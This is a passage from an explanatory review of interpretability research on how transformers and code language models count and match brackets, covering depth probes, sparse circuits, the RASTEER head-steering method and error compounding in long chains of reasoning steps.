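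Sharma and colleagues found a similar exception when they moved from brackets to subject-verb agreement. Each sentence in this test has one subject, up to three prepositional phrases whose nouns may differ from it in number, and a final slot for the verb. After "the key to the cabinets", for instance, the verb must agree with "key". Transformers of the same design scored 99.2 to 99.4 per cent. Masking the link from the verb slot to the subject in the second layer reduced three of the four models to chance, while the fourth failed only when the link was masked in both layers.

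This is a modest extension to language. The sentences come from a template, and their phrases follow one another instead of leaving clauses unfinished. As with closing brackets, the answer depends on finding one earlier token. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks may favour a single sharp attention link, and that tasks that combine several pieces of information might give a different result.

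### When the answer depends on depth

When a language has one bracket type, or several that may cross, the depth of each type determines which tokens are legal. In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn trained transformers with one layer and four heads on four such languages (Dyck-1, Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6), then trained a separate probe to read the depth of each bracket type at every token.

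A probe may score well by memorizing its examples instead of reading something the network has computed. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task with random labels. If the probe does much better on the real labels, memorization is an unlikely explanation. Tiwari and colleagues found a gap of 49 percentage points for Dyck-1 and 86 points for one of the bracket types in Shuffle-6. They suggest that depth is easier to read in Shuffle-6 because each type's depth changes only about once every six tokens.

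They also tried their probes on a transformer that they had compiled from a known program for Dyck-1 instead of training. The probes recovered depth there too, so the method can find a depth signal where one exists.

The signal is a set of counters, despite the paper's title. The experiment doesn't show that a network stores the order of different bracket types, which Dyck-2 requires. Tiwari and colleagues found depths in the networks but don't claim that the networks use them.

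*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) tested this with the same kind of network. Singh used the weights of each depth probe to calculate the single direction that mattered most to that probe, then removed that direction from the final vectors. On Shuffle-6, the share of strings with every prediction correct fell to almost zero, while removing a random direction had no effect.

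Sharma and colleagues found what looks like the opposite, but on a different task. Singh's networks had to list every legal next token, and a closing bracket in Shuffle-6 is legal exactly when the depth for its bracket type is above zero. The output layer therefore needs information about depth, whereas in Dyck-(20,10) it needs the type of the bracket on top of the stack.

The intervention changed only the final vectors, just before the output layer, so it cannot show how the network works out depth. Singh's conclusion that the network's internal computation needs the stack representation therefore goes beyond this evidence. The intervention also doesn't prove that the output uses an exact count. The direction may mainly separate zero from every other depth, and removing that distinction would be enough to ruin the predictions.

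*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence of how such a network counts. RASP is the family of programming languages that includes C-RASP. Huang and colleagues rewrote trained transformers as RASP programs and deleted every part they could without changing the predictions much. They accepted a program if it agreed with the network at every position on at least 90 per cent of strings.

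For one bracket type and a maximum depth of 4, the result had four lines. Attention gives every token equal weight, which yields the proportions of opening brackets, closing brackets and start tokens. A step at each position then compares them:

- An opening bracket is legal if the surplus of opening over closing brackets is less than four times the share of the start token.
- A closing bracket is legal if there is a surplus.
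- The string may end if there is none.

The start token occurs once, so its share is the unit for counting. After `(()`, for example, the shares are 2/4 for opening brackets, 1/4 for closing brackets and 1/4 for the start token. The surplus of opening brackets is 1/4, or one start token, so the depth is 1. This program computes and uses depth without a stack or attention to any particular bracket. The programs for maximum depths of 2 and 12 were more complicated versions of the same method.

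### Different attention, same answers

Transformers can also match several types of bracket without attending to the top of the stack. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the first layer of a two-layer transformer supplies only the type and depth of each bracket, the second layer must make every matched pair cancel out.

If the second layer gives all tokens equal weight, and the value of each closing bracket is the exact opposite of the value of its opening bracket, then the two curly brackets in `([{}` cancel out. This leaves a round bracket at depth 1 and a square bracket at depth 2, and the feed-forward network can pick the deeper one. The average shrinks as the string grows, but layer normalization compensates for this. The network therefore finds the right closing bracket even though its attention pattern is flat.

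The cancellation is also necessary, under mild conditions, for a network of this kind to make the best possible predictions at every length. If the two brackets in a matched pair did not fully cancel, inserting that pair into a string repeatedly would add the same leftover each time, until it dominated the sum. Normalization would then keep little more than the leftover's direction, and the network could no longer identify which bracket was still open.

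Many attention patterns meet this condition, and Wen and colleagues found that training produces a variety of them. They trained two-layer, one-head transformers on Dyck-(2,4) strings of fewer than 28 symbols. All the models were at least 97 per cent accurate on closing brackets, but most did not attend mainly to the stack top. Models whose attention was fixed to be uniform scored above 99 per cent.

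To measure the variety, Wen and colleagues compared the attention patterns of 40 models, each with different random starting weights, on the same string. The average squared difference was 2.20, not far below the 2.85 for randomly generated patterns. It fell to 0.24 when they fixed the first layer to provide only bracket types and depths, which suggests that much of the variation comes from how the two layers split the computation.

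Size may partly explain why almost all the models that Sharma and colleagues trained attended so sharply to the stack top. The cancelling method in its simplest form needs a separate direction for each combination of type and depth. Dyck-(2,4) has 8 combinations, which fit easily into vectors of 50 numbers, but Dyck-(20,10) has 200, and the widest models had only 64 numbers per vector. A network that looks up one bracket does not have to keep all these totals separate.

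A clear attention pattern can also be irrelevant to the task. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to copy bracket strings, and its head attended to closing brackets, a pattern that looks like structure tracking. Copying a token requires no attention, since the residual stream already carries that token.

How well a model met the cancellation condition predicted its performance better than how its attention patterns looked. On strings of 400 to 500 symbols, models whose matched pairs cancelled more completely were more accurate. Wen and colleagues then added a training penalty for any change in predictions caused by putting a balanced string before the input. The penalty improved both cancellation and accuracy on long strings.

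### Same training accuracy, different rules

The models in these experiments had to learn correct nesting. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) deliberately removed that requirement in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings with one type of bracket, but every incorrect string in training had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could therefore fit the training data perfectly either by accepting only correctly nested strings or by accepting any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, including incorrectly nested ones such as `())(`.

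All 270 models reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on strings like those in training. Li and colleagues then gave them 1,000 strings with equal numbers but incorrect nesting:

- 66 models accepted every one of these strings, as the equal-number rule would.
- 28 models rejected at least 90 per cent of them, and only three of these rejected them all.
- 18 models mostly went by the first symbol, accepting a string if it began with an opening bracket.

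The other models fell in between. None of the one-layer models learned the nesting rule. Two-layer models came closest to it most often, while three-layer models varied widely, even when they differed only in their starting weights or the order of the training data. LSTMs trained on the same strings all rejected more than 60 per cent of the test strings.

Altabaa and colleagues avoided this kind of accept-or-reject task because it is hard to design incorrect strings that rule out every shortcut. Predicting which tokens can legally come next needs only correct strings, and a model that always predicts this set correctly can also decide whether a string is correct.

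Small changes to the training data can change which rule models tend to learn. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained 100 three-layer models on the original data, and these models rejected an average of 31 per cent of the incorrectly nested test strings. They then added strings that were correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, such as `(())))`. All 100 new models learned the equal-number rule, and the average fell to 0.4 per cent. Adding strings with almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and long stretches below depth zero raised the average to 49.7 per cent. Both rules reject all the added strings, so the labels did not favour either rule.

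Li and colleagues could often tell from a model's attention which rule it would follow. Using only strings like those in training, they looked for attention heads that separate positions where the depth is below zero from all others. Among the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96 per cent rejected more than half of the test strings.

But when Li and colleagues forced all heads to attend equally to every earlier token, the effect depended on the kind of head. Models got worse at rejecting badly nested strings if their heads consistently picked out positions where the depth was below zero. Models got better if they had a more common kind of head, which picks out those positions only when the string also ends below zero. This second kind of head had therefore been making it harder to apply the nesting rule, even though it predicts the rule. On strings like those in training, the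 change lowered accuracy by only 0.6 per cent on average, so a test on such strings alone would have missed most of the effect.

### What a depth probe establishes

A successful depth probe shows that a simple calculation can recover depth from the network's activations at one place, for strings like those the probe was trained on. It does not show which rule the network follows. A model that accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets must also compute whether the depth ends at zero, and may well keep a running count to do so. This rule differs from the correct nesting rule only on strings whose depth drops below zero partway through, and a training set of correctly nested strings contains none of these.

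A signal can also be important when probes read it poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines transformers that count objects in images. In the early layers, the predictions depended on the parts of the image that contained objects, although probes could read little about the total from them. In the final layers, probes could easily read the count from those parts, but the network no longer seemed to pass it on.

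To show that a network uses depth, an experiment has to intervene where depth could still make a difference, such as at the queries and keys that select the top of the stack. It also has to compare the effect with that of random directions of the same size, and include predictions that depend on depth in the score. None of the experiments described here on Dyck languages with several bracket types does all three.

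## Bracket counting in language models trained on code

A network trained only on bracket strings can use all its weights to match them, but a language model trained on code learns bracket matching as one small skill among thousands. It also has to close brackets that appear among variable names, numbers and comments. Researchers have worked out parts of how such models do this, and in two cases the mechanism also explains particular mistakes.

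### A network with few connections

Each neuron in an ordinary transformer connects to thousands of others, which makes it hard to isolate the part that handles brackets. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models at OpenAI with far fewer connections, so that such parts would be easier to isolate. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. The models otherwise resemble GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and were trained on Python code generated by larger OpenAI models.

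In one of the 20 tests that Gao and colleagues wrote for these models, the model must close an unfinished list of numbers. After `values = [5, 3` it should write `]`, and after `values = [[5, 3` it should write `]]`, which is a single token.

Gao and colleagues gave every node an on-off switch to find the part of the network that makes this choice. A node is a very small unit, such as one neuron or one number that a layer reads from the residual stream, and an edge is a single nonzero weight between two nodes. Switching a node off fixed it at its average value over the training data. An optimization procedure then searched for the fewest nodes that could do the task with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right completion. They simplified the result by hand, which took about a day of work per circuit.

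### From bracket to decision in three steps

The simplified circuit for lists has 7 nodes and 4 edges. It begins with the embedding of `[`, the vector that represents this token before the first layer. The embedding writes to three channels of the residual stream, and an attention head in layer 2 adds them together. The sum acts as an open-bracket detector because it is active at every `[`.

The same head then averages the detector over the context. Its queries are almost zero and its keys are constant, so every token gets the same weight, as in the first layer of the two-layer construction by Yao and colleagues. If the text has n tokens and o of them are opening brackets, the head's output is proportional to o/n. The head writes this output to a single channel, which Gao and colleagues interpret as the nesting depth of the list.

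The last step turns this number into a yes-or-no decision. A head in layer 4 uses the depth signal as its query, so a stronger signal raises its attention scores. This head also has an attention sink, a fixed score b that competes for attention but contributes nothing to the output. If the tokens have scores sⱼ, their share of the attention is

Σ e^(sⱼ) / (e^b + Σ e^(sⱼ))

Because exponentials grow quickly, the tokens' share of attention jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 over a narrow range of scores. With a single token, the share is 0.7 per cent when the token's score is 5 below the sink's and 99.3 per cent when it is 5 above. The head writes almost nothing in a flat list, where the sink receives nearly all the attention, but in a nested list the tokens receive it and the head writes a positive value that leads the model to output `]]`.

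### Long lists and stray brackets

The weakness of this method is that the average depends on the length of the text as well as on the brackets. Counting each opening bracket as 1 and everything else as 0, the signal is:

| Tokens so far | One open bracket | Two open brackets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A nested list produces the same signal after 20 tokens as a flat list does after 10, so no fixed threshold can classify both correctly. A threshold of 0.15 separates nested lists from flat ones at 10 tokens, but from 14 tokens onwards it classifies every nested list as flat.

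Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict this failure and then found it in the complete model, with all its nodes switched on. As they made nested lists longer, the depth signal faded and the model began to close them with a single bracket. Their plot covers lists of up to about 70 elements. Dense models of similar capability, which have the usual number of connections, also fail on long lists.

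The circuit also predicts mistakes when an unrelated bracket comes earlier in the text. The average includes even brackets in comments, which a Python interpreter ignores. When Gao and colleagues put the comment `# Don't get distracted: [` above the flat list `values = [5, 3, 11, 3, 12`, the model closed the list with `]]`. They report this second failure only for the sparse model.

Other ways of counting avoid the fading. In the program that Huang and colleagues recovered from a small transformer, the length cancels out because the start token's share shrinks at the same rate as the surplus of opening brackets. Yao and colleagues get the same effect from layer normalization. The list circuit instead compares its average with the same threshold at every length. Short lists may have been common enough in the training data for that threshold to work most of the time.

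The circuit also does much less than a stack. It detects opening brackets, but nothing in the simplified diagram subtracts the closing ones. In `[[1, 2], [3, 4`, the average would count all three opening brackets, although the depth is 2. The circuit also doesn't store the brackets' order or types. The task requires none of this, because its only two possible answers both consist of square brackets.

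A different circuit in these models does retrieve a type. Python requires a string to close with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One signal marks any opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second, much as the small transformers of Sharma and colleagues retrieve the stack top. But the test has only one string to close, so the head doesn't have to select among several open items.

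### How well the circuit describes the model

The seven nodes do not fully explain how the model does even this small task. The channels in the circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues also left out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in the final layer, which have another 1,217 connections. They removed these parts by hand and strengthened two of the remaining signals to compensate.

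This shortcut could hide something important, so Gao and colleagues checked what the removed parts contribute. Layer 3 mostly seems to amplify the depth signal from layer 2. Deleting its contribution to the depth channel raised the model's loss on ordinary code by 0.004 per token, but replacing it with a rescaled copy of the layer 2 signal raised the loss by only 0.0007, so most of what layer 3 adds to that channel is redundant. They also ran the opposite test across their tasks, switching off only the nodes in each circuit, and performance dropped severely.

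A small circuit can perform a task well and still misrepresent how the full model does it. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a 2026 replication from the Anthropic Fellows Program, applied a similar pruning method to three tasks about ordinary sentences. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than dense ones. But the method also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which the model had to write "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. The method had apparently assembled a solution that the model does not use. In other cases, a node responded to different things in the pruned and original models.

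The replication did not examine brackets, and it set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. The list circuit also has support that the nonsense circuit lacks, because it led to a correct prediction about the unpruned model. That prediction supports the averaging step more than the exact wiring, since any mechanism that averages without correcting for length would fail in the same way.

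### Closing one to four parentheses

Larger models trained on ordinary text and code make a different mistake, which depends on depth even when the input is short. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied seven models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. Each prompt has a comment such as `#print the string 454`, followed by an unfinished line of Python:

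```
print(str(str(454
```

The model has to add `)))`. Other prompts need one, two or four closing parentheses. The prompts differ only in nesting depth and the three-digit number.

In all seven models, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) has a separate token for one, two, three and four closing parentheses. A model therefore has to determine the depth and choose the right token in one forward pass, rather than close one parenthesis at a time and check whether any remain open. It could in principle write `))` twice to close four parentheses, but Rai and colleagues found that models that start with the wrong token hardly ever recover.

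The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each model chose the right token.

| Model | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100 | 100 | 49 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 100 | 100 | 93 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 100 | 100 | 88 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama2-7b | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 99 | 100 | 98 | 87 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100 | 100 | 100 | 83 |

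Size alone does not explain the scores. GPT-2 XL, the largest of the four GPT-2 models, never closed three parentheses correctly, while GPT-2 Medium nearly always did. Random guessing among the four tokens would score 25 per cent, so a score of 0 suggests a consistent bias towards a wrong answer.

### Heads and neurons that disagree

Rai and colleagues looked for the source of this preference in the last step of the computation. The output layer multiplies the residual stream by a matrix W to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because the stream is a sum, the scores, leaving aside the final normalization, are

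h₁W + h₂W + h₃W + …

where each h is the contribution of one head or neuron. Each term can be read separately, as if that component alone were choosing the token. Rai and colleagues checked which of the four closing tokens each component scored highest, and called it accurate at a given depth if it was right on at least 70 per cent of the prompts.

Few components were accurate at more than one depth. Of the 1,024 attention heads in CodeLlama, 27 were accurate at exactly one depth, six at two, and one at all four. The components that were accurate at only one depth may not be tracking depth at all, because a head that always favours `)` would be right whenever one parenthesis is open and wrong at every other depth.

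A neuron is also limited to ranking at most two of the four tokens first, because it always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by a number that depends on the input. If the number is positive, the four tokens keep a fixed order, and if it is negative, the order reverses. One neuron in CodeLlama favours `)` when its multiplier is negative and `))))` when it is positive. A positive multiplier also raises the score of `)))`, which makes the choice between three and four parentheses less clear. Such side effects were common. Rai and colleagues found no component in any model that raised the score of a token only when that token was correct.

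The exception among CodeLlama's heads is head 0 in layer 30 (L30H0). On its own, it was right on almost 100 per cent of the prompts at all four depths, while the full model averaged 96 per cent, so the rest of the network made the answer worse. The gap is larger in GPT-2 XL, where a head was accurate for one, two and three parentheses but the full model scored 0 on three.

L30H0 attends mainly to `print`, the first function name whose parenthesis is still open. The vector at `print` cannot encode the depth, because it depends only on `print` and earlier tokens, and so is the same whether one or four parentheses follow. The depth information must come from how strongly the head attends to `print`, or from the vectors at other positions. Rai and colleagues did not trace this earlier computation.

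The model may not be counting parentheses. Each additional level of nesting in these prompts also adds `str(` between `print` and the end of the prompt, so the model could get the answer from the distance back to `print`. Prompts with longer arguments or some parentheses already closed would separate distance from depth.

### Strengthening the reliable heads

If a model has reliable components but others outweigh them, strengthening the reliable ones should fix the errors. Suppose the correct answer is `))))`, and a reliable head adds 2 points to its score relative to `)))`, while the other components together add 3 points to `)))`. The model outputs `)))`. Multiplying the reliable head's contribution by 1.6 raises it to 3.2 points, and the model outputs `))))`.

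RASTEER, Rai and colleagues' method based on this idea, ranks components first by the number of depths at which they are accurate, then by how reliably they raise the right token. It multiplies the contributions of the highest-ranked components by a factor between 1.1 and 2, chosen for each model on separate prompts. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten attention heads raised accuracy on three and four parentheses from 0 to about 100 per cent. Strengthening up to 60 heads brought every model to about 100 per cent at every depth, except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses.

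The same heads were stronger on prompts of every depth, yet the models remained almost perfect on one and two parentheses. The heads must therefore have been adding different amounts to different tokens depending on the input, rather than favouring longer tokens on every prompt.

Strengthening neurons helped little, particularly in the smaller models. Strengthening heads that matter earlier in the computation could even hurt performance. In GPT-2 Medium, adding five such heads to the ten that had fixed the task cut accuracy from about 100 to 4 per cent.

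A change that fixes parentheses might damage everything else, so Rai and colleagues also ran the adjusted models on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short Python programming problems. With 20 heads strengthened, the percentage solved changed as follows:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 30.48 | 29.87 |
| Llama2-7b | 11.58 | 17.07 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 10.36 | 10.97 |

One HumanEval problem is worth 0.61 percentage points, so CodeLlama solved one fewer and Pythia one more. Llama 2 solved nine more, though Rai and colleagues do not show that better parentheses were the reason. When the researchers strengthened up to 60 heads, CodeLlama and Pythia lost 1 to 1.5 points. The GPT-2 models could not solve any HumanEval problems before the change, so the test does not measure side effects in the models that had improved most on parentheses.

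Boosting attention heads can only help if at least one head already produces the correct answer, and the method had mixed results on arithmetic. It raised Pythia's accuracy on multiplication from 14 to 35 per cent, but GPT-2 XL still could not add.

Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial prompts may exaggerate the effect. They chose the heads using prompts from the same template as the test prompts, with only the numbers changed. GPT-2 Small is also an exception, because strengthening its heads did not solve the task. Like GPT-2 Medium, it has one head that is accurate on four parentheses, and its heads are about as reliable overall. Rai and colleagues could not find the reason for the different result.

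### A faint signal or a lost vote

Both explanations of error involve a rule that works on some inputs. In the sparse model, the rule's signal becomes too weak as the text gets longer. According to Rai and colleagues, the seven larger models produce a correct signal, but other components override it.

The two problems need different remedies. A fixed boost can help a head that other heads outweigh, because that head already ranks the right token first. It doesn't fix the averaging circuit. Doubling the depth signal would let the model handle nested lists twice as long, but it would also double the signal from flat lists, and the model would start to mistake short flat lists for nested ones. The circuit needs a correction for length, such as dividing the signal by the share of attention on the start token.

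A fading signal and outvoting also predict different patterns of mistakes. If the signal fades, errors become more common as harmless tokens accumulate, even at the same depth. Outvoting can cause errors in short prompts, and these may begin abruptly at a certain depth, as they did in Llama 2 between three and four parentheses.

One model could have both problems, because a signal that weakens with length is easier to override. L30H0 might itself become less accurate in a file of several thousand tokens, and RASTEER would then strengthen a wrong answer. A test would need to vary length and depth separately and measure both the head and the full model. Gao and colleagues varied length with only two possible depths, while Rai and colleagues varied depth only in short prompts.

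The evidence for outvoting is also incomplete. Strengthening reliable heads shows that the right answer was available inside the model, but it does not identify the components that suppressed it. A more direct test would be to remove those components and check whether the errors disappear.

### Larger and newer models

Neither case required a model to remember the order of different bracket types. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested this in Pythia-1B, a general language model whose training text included source code, using strings with four types of bracket and depths of up to 16. The model's most likely next token was the correct closing bracket about 60 per cent of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are often legal at the same point. Among the four closing brackets alone,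 it ranked the right one first in 86 per cent of cases.

Ji and colleagues switched off components and traced their effects to identify 26 heads and feed-forward networks that work in five stages. The first stage encodes each bracket, the second updates a record of the stack, the third reads the required bracket type from that record, the fourth converts the type into a closing bracket, and the fifth adjusts the final prediction. In the record, directions in the residual stream represent whether each level of the stack is occupied and by which type of bracket.

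Removing these directions from the outputs of the components that write them reduced accuracy from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent. Removing random sets of directions of the same size left accuracy between 58.4 and 62.6 per cent. This is stronger evidence of a stack than a depth probe provides, and some of the experiments on small transformers lacked the comparison with random directions. However, Ji and colleagues found the circuit using artificial bracket strings and did not identify the one that handles brackets in natural text.

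They also found that a probe could read depth well from an early layer before the model had any training, explaining 86 per cent of the variation on strings with two bracket types. Attention with random weights is presumably close to an average over the tokens, which already contains a rough count. By contrast, the distance to the most recent unclosed bracket was almost unreadable at first and became readable during training.

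Real code poses a further problem for probes because most of its nesting is shallow. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports 86 per cent accuracy for nesting depth in Python functions at the input layer of Pythia-160M, but this score reflects how often the answer is a small number. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks a language model's weight matrices into small pieces and finds a more specific signal. Two pieces of one attention layer seem to be active whenever an opening bracket, particularly an angle bracket, is unclosed.

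It is uncertain whether any of these mechanisms exist in the most capable current models. The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says there is no guarantee that the approach will extend to more capable systems. The newest models that Rai and colleagues tested on parentheses date from 2023. They cite earlier studies that found basic syntax errors, such as unbalanced parentheses, even in GPT-4's code, but those studies did not examine the model's internal workings. Altabaa and colleagues found that large pretrained models struggled with long bracket strings, but they recorded only the answers, so their test cannot show whether a signal was too weak or other components overrode it.

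## Written reasoning on deep brackets and deductions

A model that closes brackets in code chooses each token in one forward pass. If it writes out its reasoning first, it gets a new pass for every token it writes, and each pass can read all the text so far. The text then works as a memory that grows with the problem, and the number of layers no longer limits how many sequential steps the model can take.

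Take the formula `not(and(true, or(false, true)))` again. With written reasoning, a transformer can produce these lines before it answers:

```
or(false, true) = true
and(true, true) = true
not(true) = false
```

To write the first line, the model has to find an operator whose inputs it already knows and look up one result. The second line is no harder, because the result of `or` is now in the text, where the model can attend to it. A formula with a thousand nested operators needs a thousand lines, but the layers do the same small amount of work for each one.

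A recurrent network gains less memory in this way, because its own text reaches later steps only through its fixed-size state.

### How power grows with the number of steps

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of steps it writes. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer gains little. With about one step per input token, it can recognise every regular language. It can therefore track the five cups, by writing down their order after each instruction. If the number of steps may grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, including evaluating formulas and recognising any context-free language. They cannot solve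 more than this because a computer can imitate each forward pass in polynomial time.

In the proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each written token records one step of the machine: the symbol it writes, its new internal state and the direction it moves. The machine's position on the tape is the number of moves right minus the number of moves left, a running count like nesting depth. Attention finds the symbol at that position by locating the machine's most recent visit there. Yao and colleagues' two-layer construction finds the top of the stack in much the same way.

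These theorems show what a model with suitable weights could do, but not that training finds such weights. The proofs also assume that every written token is correct, whereas a trained model always has some chance of writing a wrong one. Even a polynomial number of steps can be far too many. Standard methods for general context-free grammars take a number of steps proportional to the cube of the input length, or about a billion for 1,000 tokens.

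### Bracket puzzles with and without written steps

Valle and Reid (2026), in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, tested what training does find, using transformers with four layers and about a million weights. In one of their tasks, the model reads a correctly nested string with four types of bracket and has to output the opening brackets on the way to the deepest point. Some models learned to answer directly. Others learned to write intermediate steps first, each of which removes the shallowest pair that has nothing inside it. With a short string, the steps look like this:

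```
([]{()[]})
({()[]})
({[]})
```

Only one path is now left, so the answer is `({[`.

Every string in the main experiments had 32 pairs of brackets, so depth could vary while input length stayed the same. Valle and Reid left out certain depths during training, then tested the models on those depths. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over ten training runs.

| Depths missing from training | Direct answer | Written steps |
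|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 93.6 | 95.4 |
| Middle depths | 80.5 | 98.0 |
| Greatest depths | 50.9 | 66.7 |
| Smallest depths | 39.6 | 21.6 |

Written steps improved depth generalization, though a third of the answers on the deepest strings were still wrong. They made results worse on the shallowest strings, which Valle and Reid attribute to the number of steps. Each step removes one pair until only the deepest path remains, so a string of depth 20 needs 12 removals and one of depth 8 needs 24. Models that had never seen shallow strings therefore had to write longer reasoning than any in their training data, and this was harder for them than deeper nesting.

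The extra forward passes alone do not explain the gain. When Valle and Reid replaced the contents of the written steps with dots during training, accuracy on the greatest depths fell to zero, well below that of the models that answered directly. Skipping 15 per cent of the steps at random during training raised accuracy on the greatest depths from 54.7 to 66.7 per cent.

Accuracy also depended on variety in the training data. Models that answered directly and were trained only on strings of depth 16 were 99.8 per cent accurate on new strings of the same depth and length. Their accuracy fell to 34.9 per cent on strings of other lengths and to zero at other depths.

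### How small errors add up

A model can know how to do every step and still fail at a long problem. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, describe this with a simple rule. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, that this probability never changes, that errors are independent of one another, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Two steps then succeed with probability p × p, and n steps with probability pⁿ. To find the number of steps H at which the success rate has fallen to s, set p to the power H equal to s and take logarithms:

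H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The table gives this horizon for three levels of step accuracy.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

When errors are rare, the horizon is almost inversely proportional to the error rate, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors has a horizon about ten times as long. Raising single-step accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, from 99 to 99.9 per cent, lengthens the horizon from 69 steps to 693. The horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. A model that completes 693 steps half the time can complete only about 10 if it has to succeed 99 times out of 100.

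The rule depends on the number of steps, so its consequences for nesting depth vary with the shape of the problem. A chain of single calls has one step per level, and at 99 per cent accuracy per step it could be 69 levels deep before the success rate fell to half. If every operator above the bottom level instead has two operators as inputs, a formula of depth d contains 2ᵈ − 1 operators. The same model's success rate then drops below half after 6 levels, which contain 63 operators. Accuracy of 99.9 per cent extends this to 9 levels, and 99.99 per cent to 12, so each tenfold cut in errors adds only about three levels.

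### Carrying out a plan that is already there

Sinha and colleagues tested the rule's assumptions with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to the running total and report the new total. The task is long but not nested, because the model has to track only one total however many words it receives.

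The first models tested were from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models answered correctly for considerably more turns than smaller ones, although nearly all of them found the single steps easy.

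The assumption of constant accuracy was wrong. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, and this score fell as the conversation went on. The growing length of the text or the earlier mistakes in it could have caused the decline. To separate these causes, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

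Both reasons played a part. Even with a perfect history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost hardly any accuracy from length alone, but they too made more mistakes when their history contained more mistakes. One mistake therefore makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with another error.

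Telling models to check their earlier totals did not fully solve the problem. Checking used up space in the context and sometimes introduced new arithmetic errors. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped more, but this works only when the latest total contains everything the model needs.

Reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering, behaved differently. When Qwen3 models reasoned this way, their accuracy stayed stable at turn 100 even if every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. The training method may also have helped, because it rewards correct results instead of likely continuations.

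Sinha and colleagues then put all the words into one turn and measured the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, managed more than 100. The next table gives the results for four other reasoning models from 2025 and the step accuracy implied by the compounding rule.

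| Model | Longest list | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

If the rule holds, a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per step explains why GPT-5's list was 18 times as long as Gemini's. The implied per-step figures are rough, since a model may correct itself while it reasons or add several numbers at once.

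Taking the majority answer from many direct attempts raised Gemma 3's accuracy only slightly. Written step-by-step reasoning helped more with the same total number of tokens.

The failures without written reasoning do not confirm the theoretical limit on one forward pass. In theory, a fixed number of layers can add a list of numbers, so the models had not learned to do it. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of two-by-two matrices, where the order matters and theorists expect a fixed number of layers to fail on long lists. Without written reasoning, no model could multiply even two matrices. But a single product involves several multiplications and additions, so this failure does not confirm the limit either.

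### Long and short bracket strings

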